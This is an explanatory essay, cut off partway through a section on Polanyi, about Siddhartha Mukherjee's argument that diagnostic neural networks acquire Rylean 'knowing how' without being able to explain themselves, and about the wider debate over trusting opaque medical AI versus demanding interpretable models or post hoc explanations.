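# Siddhartha Mukherjee on "knowing how" and diagnostic AI that cannot explain itself

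## Mukherjee's argument: knowing that, knowing how and knowing why

Siddhartha Mukherjee is an oncologist at Columbia University who won a Pulitzer Prize for *The Emperor of All Maladies*, his 2010 history of cancer. He also writes about medicine for the *New Yorker* and runs a company that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to design drugs. In April 2017 the magazine published his essay "A.I. Versus M.D.", about how doctors learn to diagnose disease and whether a machine can learn the same skill.

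The essay came out when programs called neural networks had begun to match specialists at reading some medical images. A neural network learns from examples, by adjusting many numerical weights, rather than from rules people give it. People can check whether its answers are right but cannot follow how it gets from the image to the answer, which is known as opacity. A doctor who uses such a program therefore relies on an unexplained diagnosis. Mukherjee described what the program has learned using the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how. He added a third kind of knowledge, which he called knowing why.

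### Ryle's distinction

Knowing that is knowledge of facts, which a person can state in sentences. Knowing how is the skill of doing something well, and a skilled person may be unable to turn it into rules. Mukherjee likes to explain the difference with a bicycle. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Siddhartha Mukherjee points to problems in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a 2022 talk in which he said that parents teach a child to ride by showing the child how, not by handing over a manual that gives the right pressure for each pedal.

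The bicycle example is Mukherjee's own. Ryle (1945) used chess in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a lecture to the Aristotelian Society in London. In his example, a strong player tells a weak one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of, and the weak player memorises them all. The weak player may still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position in front of him, or sees it but cannot work out how to apply it. The strong player's advantage is therefore not that he knows more truths.

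Ryle's opponent, whom he called the intellectualist, thinks that an act is intelligent because the person first considers a rule and then carries it out. Ryle's main argument against this view is a regress:

1. Suppose that every intelligent act gets its intelligence from an earlier act of consulting a rule.
2. People can consult rules well or badly. They can choose a rule that does not suit the case, or choose the right one and misapply it.
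3. So the consulting has to be intelligent too.
4. But then, by the original supposition, it needs an earlier consultation of its own, this time of a rule about which rules to choose and how to apply them.
5. That consultation needs another before it, and so on without end. Nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false. At some point a person must simply be able to do the thing well. Ryle compared the intellectualist's picture to a world where nobody has money and everyone hopes to borrow some.

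One way out of the regress is to say that skilled people follow their rules unconsciously. Ryle called this a "shuffle", since a person could have all the rules stored away and still use them foolishly. Some recent philosophers, including Jason Stanley, reply that stored knowledge can guide behaviour without being deliberately consulted, which would prevent the regress from starting. Julia Tanney answers in *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that this leaves the success of the performance as mysterious as before. Mukherjee's argument does not depend on this dispute, because he needs only the weaker claim that someone can be good at a task without being able to state the rules for it.

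Even here, Ryle's support for Mukherjee is less straightforward than it looks. Mukherjee likes to quote his line "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed", which means that people cook and argue well before a Mrs Beeton or an Aristotle studies what they do and writes down the principles, which are useful mainly to beginners. Ryle thought that one could always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. Later in the lecture he said that experts can only show what they know and cannot tell it. The two remarks are consistent if he meant that even an accurate written account of a skill does not give the reader the skill, rather than that nobody can write the account.

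Mukherjee also uses the terms more loosely than Ryle did. Tanney points out that "knowing that" is close to a technical term in Ryle's lecture, where it refers to considering instructions, such as recipes, to guide what one is doing. Mukherjee uses it to mean knowing facts of any kind.

### From the radiology trainee to the neural network

The essay opens with young doctors learning to find the early signs of stroke on brain scans. In a summary for Science-Based Medicine by Harriet Hall, a retired family physician, a trainee notices a spot that "looks funny" but cannot say why. Later scans show a stroke developing exactly there. The trainee admits that no rule book would have led to the spot and that the process was partly subconscious.

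Ryle's regress explains why a better rule book might not have helped much. If it had contained a rule about faint dark patches, the trainee would still have had to see which patches were faint in the way that matters, and a second rule about faintness would have raised the same difficulty.

Mukherjee argues that experienced doctors often recognise a disease the way most people recognise a rhinoceros, without first ruling out other large animals. Medical schools, by contrast, teach a method that looks like rule-following. Students learn to collect facts from the patient's history and examination, list the possible causes, judge how likely each one is, and test the leading candidate.

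Older diagnostic software only followed rules that programmers had written about what to look for in an electrocardiogram or a mammogram. The results were mixed. According to Hall's account of the essay, when computers began marking suspicious areas on mammograms, doctors performed more breast biopsies but found fewer of the small invasive cancers that are most important for screening to catch.

A neural network gets its ability differently, and the essay's main example was a classifier of skin lesions. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, started with a network that had already learned general visual features from about 1.28 million photographs of everyday things in 1,000 categories. They removed its final layer, which sorted pictures into those categories, and retrained the whole network on skin images that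 dermatologists had labelled. The full collection held 129,450 images, and the team sorted the diseases into 757 classes for training.

Training repeats one cycle many times. The program shrinks a photograph to 299 by 299 pixels and feeds each pixel into the network as numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes them on, and the last layer produces a probability for each of the 757 classes. The program then compares these probabilities with the dermatologist's label and calculates an error. It works backwards through the layers, calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In the simplest version of the method, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η × (∂*E*/∂*w*), where *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes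 with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Esteva and colleagues began with a step size of 0.001 and used a refinement of this rule. They also rotated, cropped and flipped the photographs so that the network would not depend on the camera angle.

When training ends, the weights stay fixed and the network can classify photographs it has never met. To get the probability of melanoma, the program adds up the probabilities of all the finer classes that are kinds of melanoma. At no stage does anyone write down what a melanoma looks like. Earlier systems had needed people to choose the visual features that mattered, and this one needed only pixels and labels. Whatever it had learned lay in millions of weights, none of which means much by itself. This is the likeness Mukherjee saw with the trainee: both get the answer right, and neither can say how. (Whether Ryle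 would have granted a machine any know-how at all is another matter.)

Hall gives the essay's figures as 72% correct for the computer and 66% for the dermatologists on a test of recognising melanoma. The figures are real, but they come from a weaker test, which involved sorting lesions of every kind into benign, malignant and non-neoplastic (not a growth). The network scored 72.1%, and the two dermatologists who took the test scored 65.56% and 66.0%. With nine categories instead of three, the scores were nearly equal, at 55.4% for the network and 53.3% and 55.0% for the dermatologists. Dermatologists had also labelled the lesions, and biopsy had not confirmed every label, so the test partly measured agreement with other dermatologists. Esteva and colleagues themselves called this measure inconclusive.

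Their main test, which was better, used 376 images for which a biopsy had settled the diagnosis. For each image, they asked at least 21 dermatologists whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion or reassure the patient. They measured sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the reader catches, and specificity, the share of benign lesions that the reader leaves alone. Each dermatologist has one pair of these numbers, but the network has a curve of them, because it gives each image a probability of malignancy and its users can choose how high that must be before they act. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also sends more healthy people for biopsies. Most of the dermatologists fell below the network's curve, which means that for each of them there was a threshold at which the network would have had both higher sensitivity and higher specificity.

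People have conflated the two tests ever since. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024) lists the study as having 21 human participants with an accuracy of 65.78%, but that figure is the average for the two dermatologists in the weaker test. The result also could not be reproduced, according to *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* (2019), because Esteva's group had not released its data or tried its classifier on a public benchmark. The study is now part of the field's history, but it did show that a network could learn a visual skill from labelled examples to roughly a specialist's level, on still photographs and without the patient in the room, which is all the essay's argument requires.

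### Knowing why

Later in 2017, Mukherjee gave his most direct account of what would be left for doctors once machines had both the facts and the skill. It appeared in *Medicine at the Crossroads of Technology and Humanity*, an interview with AAMCNews, the news service of the Association of American Medical Colleges. He said that computers could already know facts, and that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would extend diagnosis to knowing how. Doctors would keep a "third realm" that would be hard even for ambitious programs. This was knowing why, which included understanding mechanisms and how disease disturbs the body, designing experiments and clinical trials, and understanding human beings. He expected medicine to depend more and more on machines for knowing how, leaving doctors free to ask why.

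In one scene of the essay, Mukherjee watches a dermatologist at work in a busy clinic. Besides naming what she sees, she wants to know why the rash is there and whether it appeared when the patient changed shampoo. A classifier that receives only a photograph cannot take the change of shampoo into account.

This division of labour gives machines a fairly large role, and Mukherjee did not tell doctors to distrust a program until it could give its reasons. He gave plenty of space to Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist who did much to develop neural networks and whose family had received a cancer diagnosis that later proved wrong. *AI think piece*, Dave Pearson's 2017 notice of the essay for people who work in medical imaging, quotes Hinton asking, "Why not let machines help us?" The essay raises the prospect that AI will assist doctors and not replace them, though Pearson notes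 that Mukherjee did not treat this as settled.

The third category, knowing why, is the weak point because it combines several different things. Understanding the mechanism of a disease is causal knowledge, and much of it can go into a textbook. Designing a good experiment is a skill. Ryle used the good experimentalist as an example of knowing how, and described a scientist as someone who primarily knows how to settle questions and only secondarily knows a lot of facts. So on Ryle's terms, part of the knowing why that Mukherjee reserves for doctors is knowing how. If machines can acquire one skill from examples, Mukherjee needs a further argument to show that they could not acquire this one. In the interview he says that humans have unique capacities and that inventing something new takes creativity, but he is stating his conclusion more than arguing for it.

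His other worry is stronger. At the end of the essay, he argues that medical discovery often begins in the clinic, when a doctor notices something odd and keeps puzzling over it. Knowing why grows out of that puzzlement, which comes to people who look at patients and scans all day. If a machine does the looking, doctors who were supposed to have more time to ask why may have less to wonder about. The essay also mentions automation bias, the tendency of people to become less alert when a machine is keeping watch, and compares it to a child never learning to spell because the phone corrects everything. He was more cheerful a few months later, when AAMCNews asked whether humans would learn less as machines learned more, and he answered that "we will learn different things."

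Mukherjee still values unexplained observations. In *Siddhartha Mukherjee's Evolving View of Cancer*, an interview with McDonough (2026), he describes how the researcher Philippe Shubik found that an inflammatory substance made an experimental cancer grow enormously. Shubik could not say why, but he published the finding anyway for others to think about. It took some fifty years to find the mechanism. The example is a laboratory experiment that did not involve a machine, but it shows that Mukherjee does not object to a result without an explanation, as long as somebody keeps looking for one.

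### What he has said since

In November 2022 Mukherjee gave a plenary address to the Radiological Society of North America in Chicago. The society's own paper, the RSNA Daily Bulletin, reported that he described AI as a useful adjunct to radiology and not a threat to it. But he also made a complaint that was much less prominent in 2017. Neural networks, he said in remarks quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology, "still remain black boxes". He said that most of them classify a lesion as benign or malignant without indicating why, and that doctors hesitate to use them because medical training teaches doctors to think about why. His example was a skin-cancer classifier that had been responding to marks people had made on the images.

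In 2017, "why" was a question about the disease that doctors would keep, such as what causes a rash or how a tumour grows. In 2022, it is a question about the program, such as what led it to call a lesion malignant. An answer to one need not answer the other. A network might show exactly which part of a photograph led to its diagnosis without explaining the biology of melanoma, and a doctor could understand that biology very well and have no idea why the network had picked out a particular mole. The 2017 division of labour works even if the machine never gives a reason, because the doctor explains the disease. In the 2022 complaint, the doctor wants reasons from the machine too.

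The report of the talk places current AI systems towards the "knowing that" side and says that getting knowing how into them may be something of a roadblock. This is hard to reconcile with what Mukherjee told AAMCNews in 2017, when he presented the move from facts to know-how as the whole point of deep learning. He may have changed his mind, but the report is weak evidence of that. The sentence is the reporter's paraphrase, not a quotation, and the rest of the talk as reported does not support it, since a black box that classifies lesions well but cannot explain how is much closer to knowing how than to knowing that.

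Mukherjee himself was more hopeful at that point. After quoting Ryle on rules and birds, he said that "we'll understand what these lived rules are" as the field moves forward. He did not explain whether he meant the rules in doctors' heads or those in networks' weights. Either way, he was predicting that people would eventually spell out a skill that nobody could yet put into words, much as Ryle thought Mrs Beeton had done for cooking.

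Since then his work on AI has moved mostly to drugs. He told Eric Topol, a cardiologist who interviewed him in about early 2024, that he was already heavily involved in AI-based drug discovery with proprietary algorithms. He later founded Manas AI with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Hindustan Times' *Medicine is AI’s real test, and India has a historic opportunity* (2026) identifies him as its chief executive. He therefore has a commercial interest in the success of medical AI, which he did not have in this form when he wrote the essay. Manas AI designs molecules, so the interest bears less directly on diagnostic software, but it is still relevant to his claims about what machines can do.

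In a 2025 Masters of Scale interview, *How AI can unlock life-saving cures*, Mukherjee calls the company's models "neuro-symbolic". They learn from data, as other neural networks do, but must also obey rules of physics and chemistry that people have written down, so they combine the two kinds of software he contrasted in his 2017 essay. He adds that people check the work at every step, and gives the example of a molecule, already well into trials, that his chemists rejected after one look because it was flat and aromatic, and such molecules barely dissolve. The chemists recognised the problem as quickly as one recognises a rhinoceros, but unlike the trainee with the funny-looking scan, they could say what was wrong. Mukherjee wants that knowledge fed back into the system so that it stops proposing similar structures.

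He has said less about diagnosis. The notes to GZERO World's *How AI will revolutionize medicine with Siddhartha Mukherjee* include radiology and diagnostics among the fields that he thinks AI is already changing. His line in that conversation, "the machine learns it, and it learns it forever", refers to the design of new chemical compounds (GZERO Media, 2025). In *The New Science of Cancer*, Harris (2026) lists topics for a July conversation with him, which include AI only as a means of finding drugs. The General Podcast comes closer to his earlier theme. Its undated notes include "tacit knowledge", which guides what people do but which they cannot fully put into words, among the things that large language models still miss. The phrase may be the producers', and language models are not image classifiers, but including it is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines took over the know-how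 in 2017.

When he does discuss diagnosis, his main concern is context. He told McDonough that a lump in the lung of a 20-year-old who has never smoked is unlikely to be cancer, while a mass in the lung of a 70-year-old smoker with a cough is much more worrying. This is Bayesian reasoning, in which the chance of disease after a test depends on the chance before it. An imaginary scan might catch 90% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy people. If one in 1,000 people scanned has the cancer, fewer than 1% of the positive results are correct, but if one in ten has it, half are. A classifier that receives only the image cannot adjust for the patient's risk before the scan.

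Mukherjee is happy for machines to help with that as well. In WBUR's *Siddhartha Mukherjee on understanding cancer now* (2025), he suggests that AI could combine a person's genes, exposures and other risks into a score used to decide who should be screened. In the Masters of Scale interview, he imagines a program that searches five million electrocardiograms for small features no doctor has ever looked at and identifies the people who will develop heart failure within five years, so that doctors can try to prevent it. Such a prediction would come with no reasons a cardiologist could recognise, and he doesn't ask for any in either interview.

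## Should doctors rely on a diagnosis that comes without reasons?

A cardiologist who received a prediction like that would have to decide whether to act on it. Some philosophers and doctors think a good track record is reason enough. Others want a model whose workings they can understand, or at least an explanation of each answer, and they disagree about whether such explanations are worth having.

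### Tested reliability

Much of medicine already relies on track records rather than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without a settled explanation of why it steadies mood. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that opaque programs are "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". He also thinks that patients suffer when doctors value explanations above careful testing. For decades surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that this simple theory was wrong.

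Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, made a similar case by applying a theory called computational reliabilism to medical AI. Durán and another colleague, Formanek, had worked the theory out earlier for computer simulations. A doctor is justified in believing a program's result if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that it does:

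- checks against known answers and experimental data
- tests of whether a result reflects the thing modelled or is an artefact of the model
- the program's history of success and failure in use
- the judgement of experts

The theory's formal definition requires only that a reliable program's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable program that has been lucky so far. A program that was right 60% of the time could pass if the lucky one was right 50% of the time. A hospital therefore can't use the definition to decide how reliable a program must be.

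Durán and Jongsma's argument against demanding explanations resembles Ryle's regress. If a second program explains the first by drawing a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that mattered most, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the heat map matches what the first program did. If that reason has to be another explanation, the same problem recurs. If testing is enough to justify trusting the heat map, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be enough for the diagnosis. But Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent on this point. They say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, and later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a program is reliable.

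Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT who builds programs that read mammograms, calls the black box problem "a myth". In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, she argues that methods for interpreting a network's results already exist, and that doctors don't need to understand how a program decides because they already use technology they don't understand, such as MRI scanners. Only the second argument supports relying on an unexplained diagnosis. The first is hard to reconcile with her remark in the same article that current models capture patterns too subtle for the human eye to understand.

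The comparisons with scanners and drugs have limits. A radiologist may not understand an MRI machine, but physicists do. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a program's accuracy depends on the images and patients it is used on. Durán and Jongsma accept this, and note that IBM's cancer program Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Isaac Kohane, a physician and bioinformatician at Harvard, told Undark that his biggest concern was that no one really knew how well the new models worked. He wanted to know their rates of false positives and false negatives over time. His objection is consistent with the reliability standard, but it implies that many programs have not met it.

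Durán and Jongsma also don't tell doctors to do whatever a reliable program suggests. If a program correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, though both want to keep the baby safe. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues discussed this gap between justified belief and justified action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021). They found some of the arguments compelling but still saw "reasons for fear". Blackman, reviewing the whole debate in 2025, similarly found a compelling case against opaque programs that act on their own, but not against every medical program that lacks an explanation.

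### The double standard

Mukherjee's trainee could not explain what was funny about the spot on the scan, but nobody concludes that the trainee should stop reading scans. Anyone who demands reasons from a machine has to account for this. Durán and Jongsma cite John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that it is a mistake to hold medical AI to a higher standard of transparency than people, or to assume that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. We usually accept the reasons a doctor gives afterwards, though these may not be what produced the judgement.

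People usually justify trusting a doctor's unexplained diagnosis over a program's by saying that the doctor can be questioned, trained and held responsible. Questioning is the best of these reasons. A supervisor can ask a trainee whether the shading or the edge looked wrong, and the trainee can look again or admit to being unsure. The answer may be partly invented, but it gives the supervisor something to check. Training is a weaker reason, since engineers can retrain a network. Responsibility is the least convincing, because the doctor who uses a program can answer for its mistakes, as doctors already do with scanners.

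I think a more important difference is that people know roughly how doctors go wrong. No trainee would mistake a surgeon's pen mark for part of a mole, so nobody has to test doctors for that error, but a neural network does have to be tested for it. This justifies testing the network more, but requiring it to give reasons would need a further argument.

### Ink on the skin

Mukherjee described a mistake of this kind in his 2022 talk. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology, researchers trained a program on hundreds of thousands of skin lesions, and it did well on a large test set. The researchers then discovered that the program was detecting a yellow mark that radiologists had put on the training images they thought showed cancer. "It's a case of garbage in, garbage out," Mukherjee said. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but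 has nothing to do with the disease. Test images from the same collection contain the same shortcut, which raises the program's score.

The best-known study of the problem is Winkler and colleagues' *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. They photographed each lesion before and after marking the skin with a violet surgical marker, and also cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

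| Images | Melanomas caught (sensitivity) | Harmless moles cleared (specificity) | False alarms among 107 harmless moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| Violet ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |

The moles were the same each time, so the ink must have caused most of the extra false alarms. Cropping the images worked better than having no ink, which suggests that other things around the lesion were also misleading the network.

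Mukherjee's details do not match this study. The ink was violet, Winkler's team applied it themselves, and they only suspected that marks in the training images had caused the problem. Yellow ink would also be unusual. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026), for which annotators checked every image in a public collection, lists the typical colours as black, purple, green, red and blue. Radiologists don't normally mark moles, either. Mukherjee may have had another case in mind, or the details may have changed in the telling, but the published figures are bad enough to support his point.

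Ink is one of several shortcuts in skin images. A ruler also predicts cancer, because clinicians put one beside lesions that worry them, as *CAMEO* (2026) explains. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found a unit in one skin-cancer network that responded to the scale bar. The network used this unit slightly more for melanoma than for other diagnoses.

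Winkler's team caught the ink problem with an experiment and didn't need an explanation. Their heat maps also pointed to the ink, but the paired photographs had already shown its effect. Somebody first had to suspect the ink, however. Testing at clinics that don't mark lesions could have exposed the fault, though not its cause, without that guess, since shortcuts tend to show up as differences in accuracy between devices and clinical settings.

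An explanation can help reveal when a model relies on the wrong features. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested thousands of English words to see which visual features pushed an open model that takes both images and text towards answering "malignant". "Tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) ranked near the top, and the images that best fitted those words showed blue and purple ink. When the researchers drew dots on pictures of plain skin, the model's estimate of malignancy rose. Adding worked examples to the prompt removed the effect for lighter skin but not for darker skin, a difference that a single overall accuracy figure would not have shown.

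People who have only the explanation in front of them do much worse. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to judge whether a program that identified dog breeds was fit to use. Some of the programs relied on a planted shortcut. Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts missed them with all three kinds of explanation tested. Among those who had been warned, only one kind helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scores explanations differently and concludes, more hopefully, that some of them may reveal an unknown shortcut. On this evidence, better testing would have been enough to catch the ink, though an explanation could have shortened the search.

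### Models a doctor can read

Rich Caruana, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, worked on a model with a flaw that ordinary testing would probably have missed. In the 1990s he trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it was the most accurate model in the project. A student presentation on his work by Verma and Gill gives its AUC as 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

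Another model trained on the same data was less accurate but produced rules in plain words. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he asked doctors about the pattern, and they thought it was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia that these patients usually went straight into hospital, sometimes into intensive care, and the treatment saved them. A program that used the pattern to choose whom to admit could have sent home the people who most needed hospital care.

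The project rejected the neural network and used logistic regression, where each factor has one weight that a person can change. According to slides by Caruana (2017), the network had "probably" learned the asthma rule too. He was more worried that it might have learned other bad patterns that the rule-based model had missed.

He and his colleagues have since developed a learning method based on generalised additive models, an established statistical technique that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. For a probability of death *p*, the usual form is:

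log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value, each *x* is one fact about the patient, such as age, and each *f* is a curve learned from the data. The model takes a score from each curve and adds the scores up. A doctor can look at the curve for age or the score for asthma separately and correct it if it makes no sense. Later versions add terms for pairs of facts. Caruana's slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) list other things a readable model learned: chest pain, heart disease and a blocked airway all appeared to lower the risk.

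A defender of tested reliability can answer that the model correctly predicted who would die under the care patients were already getting, and that the mistake was to use that prediction to decide who needed care. Caruana largely agrees, and says the same model would suit a health insurer. But the asthma rule is harder to catch than the ink shortcut, which fails at a clinic that doesn't mark moles. The asthma rule would hold at every hospital that treats asthma patients promptly, so testing at more hospitals would only make it look more reliable. A trial in which the program chose whom to admit might reveal the problem, but some of the patients could die, so being able to read the model was a real safeguard here.

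According to *Putting explainable AI in context*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that an interpretable model can in principle replace any opaque one, and that medicine should not use black boxes at all. Nick (2017) had already made a milder version of this argument in reply to Mukherjee, in a letter to the *New Yorker*. The magazine did not print it, and he posted it in *Machine Learning and Clinical Decision Making*. He agreed that it is a lot to ask anyone to trust a black box with life-and-death decisions, but objected that predictive models don't have to be opaque, and he wanted researchers to put more effort into transparent ones. However, his group worked on predicting infectious disease, and he did not show that a transparent model could read a photograph of a mole.

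The claim that readable models lose no accuracy is weakest for images. Caruana's 2016 workshop abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, described his readable models as "often as accurate" as complex ones. In 2024 he told the North Carolina Medical Journal that they were "just as accurate". In the same interview he mentioned proposals to make such models compulsory in health care, but only for tabular data, meaning records with a column for each fact. A column for age means the same thing for every patient, but a pixel doesn't, because the mole may be anywhere in the picture. The skin classifier in Mukherjee's essay took in 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers, and a doctor would learn nothing from a separate curve for each.

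One way round this is a concept bottleneck model, which first scores an image for features that dermatologists have names for, such as streaks or an irregular network of pigment, and then bases its diagnosis on those scores. The second step is readable, but the first is still a neural network. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained one on experts' labels for seven features and got an average AUC of 0.849. On images from another centre it still did well on some features, but scored only 0.58 at telling an atypical pigment network from a typical one. A doctor could read "atypical pigment network" in such a model's reasoning and have little idea whether the lesion had one. Caruana has a good case that readable models lose little or no accuracy on hospital records, but for images Rudin's claim is still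 only about what is possible in principle.

### Explanations added afterwards

To keep a neural network's accuracy, a hospital can add a separate method that explains the network's answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called this approach a "false hope" in 2021. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues have made a similar argument, which HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises. The added method finds a simpler function that approximates the network's outputs, but the network still makes the decisions. The two can agree on most patients and differ on the one the doctor is treating, in which case the doctor gets a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. If the simpler function always agreed with the network, the hospital could use it instead.

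Heat maps also leave room for doctors to fill in the explanation they expect. One that highlights a mole shows where the important pixels are, but not whether the colour, border or size mattered. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, complained to Undark that people look at the pretty pictures and pick "the one that looks like what they wanted to see". Adebayo and colleagues also found that methods of this kind can wrongly suggest that a sound model relies on a shortcut.

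More sophisticated explanations can fail too. Rahman and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to detect one known feature each, so they knew the correct explanation for each one. An established method that explains networks in terms of named concepts identified the right feature for 11 of them. The team's own method, which edits one feature of an image at a time and measures how the output changes, identified all 16. But it had failed an earlier test that the team had set in advance, and classifiers trained on scrambled labels also produced results that looked significant.

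*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a recent article in the *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that these explanations only approximate how a network works, but argues that critics ask too much of them. It claims that an approximation can still help doctors predict what a program will do, make doctors and programs more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The first claim seems right, since a rough guide to when a program fails is better than none. The second has to be tested by experiment. The third benefit is also a risk, because a plausible explanation can help a doctor justify a wrong decision as easily as a right one.

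### What patients are owed

Even a perfectly reliable program might leave patients without enough information to discuss their care. Doctors have a duty to explain treatment options and obtain informed consent, and both happen in conversation. If a doctor can say only that the computer found cancer, the patient has little to question or take to another doctor. Eric Topol hopes that AI will free doctors from routine work and give them more time for patients. Hatherley (2023), in the philosophy thesis *Data over dialogue*, thinks AI is more likely to damage trust, empathy and communication between doctors and patients, and that greater accuracy alone would not prevent this.

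Durán and Jongsma reply that patients need to understand the choice they face, and can do so without understanding the algorithm. Their example is a program that ranks treatments by how long they extend life, used on a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. The patient's autonomy is at risk because the ranking depends on a value judgment made for the patient, with no alternative offered. Offering several treatments, with their risks and side effects, would fix this, but showing how the program calculated the ranking would not.

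This works well for treatment and less well for diagnosis. Someone deciding whether to have a mole removed needs to know how likely it is to be cancer and what happens if they wait, and a well-tested program can help with both. The doctor can still explain the disease, which belongs to Mukherjee's knowing why. But a patient who doubts the diagnosis needs some way to challenge it, and a second opinion or a biopsy might reveal an error caused by a pen mark that the program's general error rate wouldn't show. An unfaithful explanation would be worse than none, since the patient would be consenting because of a reason that wasn't the real one. Evan Hackstadt, a student intern at Santa Clara University's ethics centre, warns in *Beyond Explainability* that flawed explanations threaten both doctors' duties and patients' rights.

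The debate depends partly on two factual disputes. The first is whether anyone can state what a network has learned. Rudin's position on images and Barzilay's confidence that the black box can be opened both depend on the answer. The second is whether doctors and patients make better decisions when they get reasons. If they don't, even a faithful explanation adds little to a good track record.

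## Can what a network has learned be put into words?

In his essay, Mukherjee assumes that a skin classifier knows how to recognise melanoma. Ryle might have disagreed, because in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he separated skill from mere habit. A skilled person notices mistakes, corrects them and adapts to new cases. A person acting from habit does the same thing every time and, Ryle wrote, "is not exercising care or trying to correct or improve his performance" (quoted in Hertzberg, *Acting automatically*, 2023).

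### Skill or habit

Once training ends, a classifier fits Ryle's description of habit quite well. Its weights are fixed, so if it labels a melanoma harmless today, it will label the same photograph harmless tomorrow. It did improve during training, but a separate procedure corrected its mistakes. It is less like habit in that it can classify moles it wasn't trained on, which simple repetition would not allow. But the violet ink in Winkler's photographs, which a trainee would have ignored, misled the network.

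Hertzberg thinks Ryle confused two senses of "automatically", which made acting without attention look like acting badly. Experts do many things automatically and well, but people also use the word to excuse a slip, as in William James's story of a man who goes to dress for dinner and absent-mindedly undresses and gets into bed. If Hertzberg is right, a classifier's lack of attention doesn't show that it lacks skill. The ink errors are better evidence of that because, as in James's story, a familiar cue set off a routine in the wrong circumstances.

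The English phrase "knowing how" adds to the confusion because it can mean either being able to do something or knowing how it is done well enough to teach it. Hertzberg notes that Ryle's German translator found no equivalent and used *Können* (being able) and *Wissen* (knowing) instead. A classifier can sort moles but cannot teach anyone to do it. Mukherjee can fairly use the term for a tested ability, but it is misleading if it suggests that the classifier works carefully and learns from each mistake.

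Some philosophers reject Ryle's contrast. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how is itself knowledge of a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a simple version of this view, on which knowing how to swim means knowing that a particular way of swimming is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that an instructor can point at a swimmer and truthfully say "that is a way you could swim", and the pupil may believe it and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that the pupil must know the fact in a practical form, one that can guide action. Critics find this obscure, or suspect that knowing a fact in a practical form is just know-how under another name.

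If Stanley and Williamson are right, Mukherjee's trainee knows a fact, that an early stroke looks like *this*, and only lacks the words for "this". Mukherjee could still distinguish what people can state from what they can only do, but not as two basic kinds of knowledge. If anything, the search for a network's rules would seem slightly more hopeful, since people can often put into words a fact they first knew in another form.

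### Tacit knowledge in people and machines

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of tacit knowledge, writing that "we can know more than we can tell." *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts his observation that we can pick a familiar face out of a million without being able to say how.

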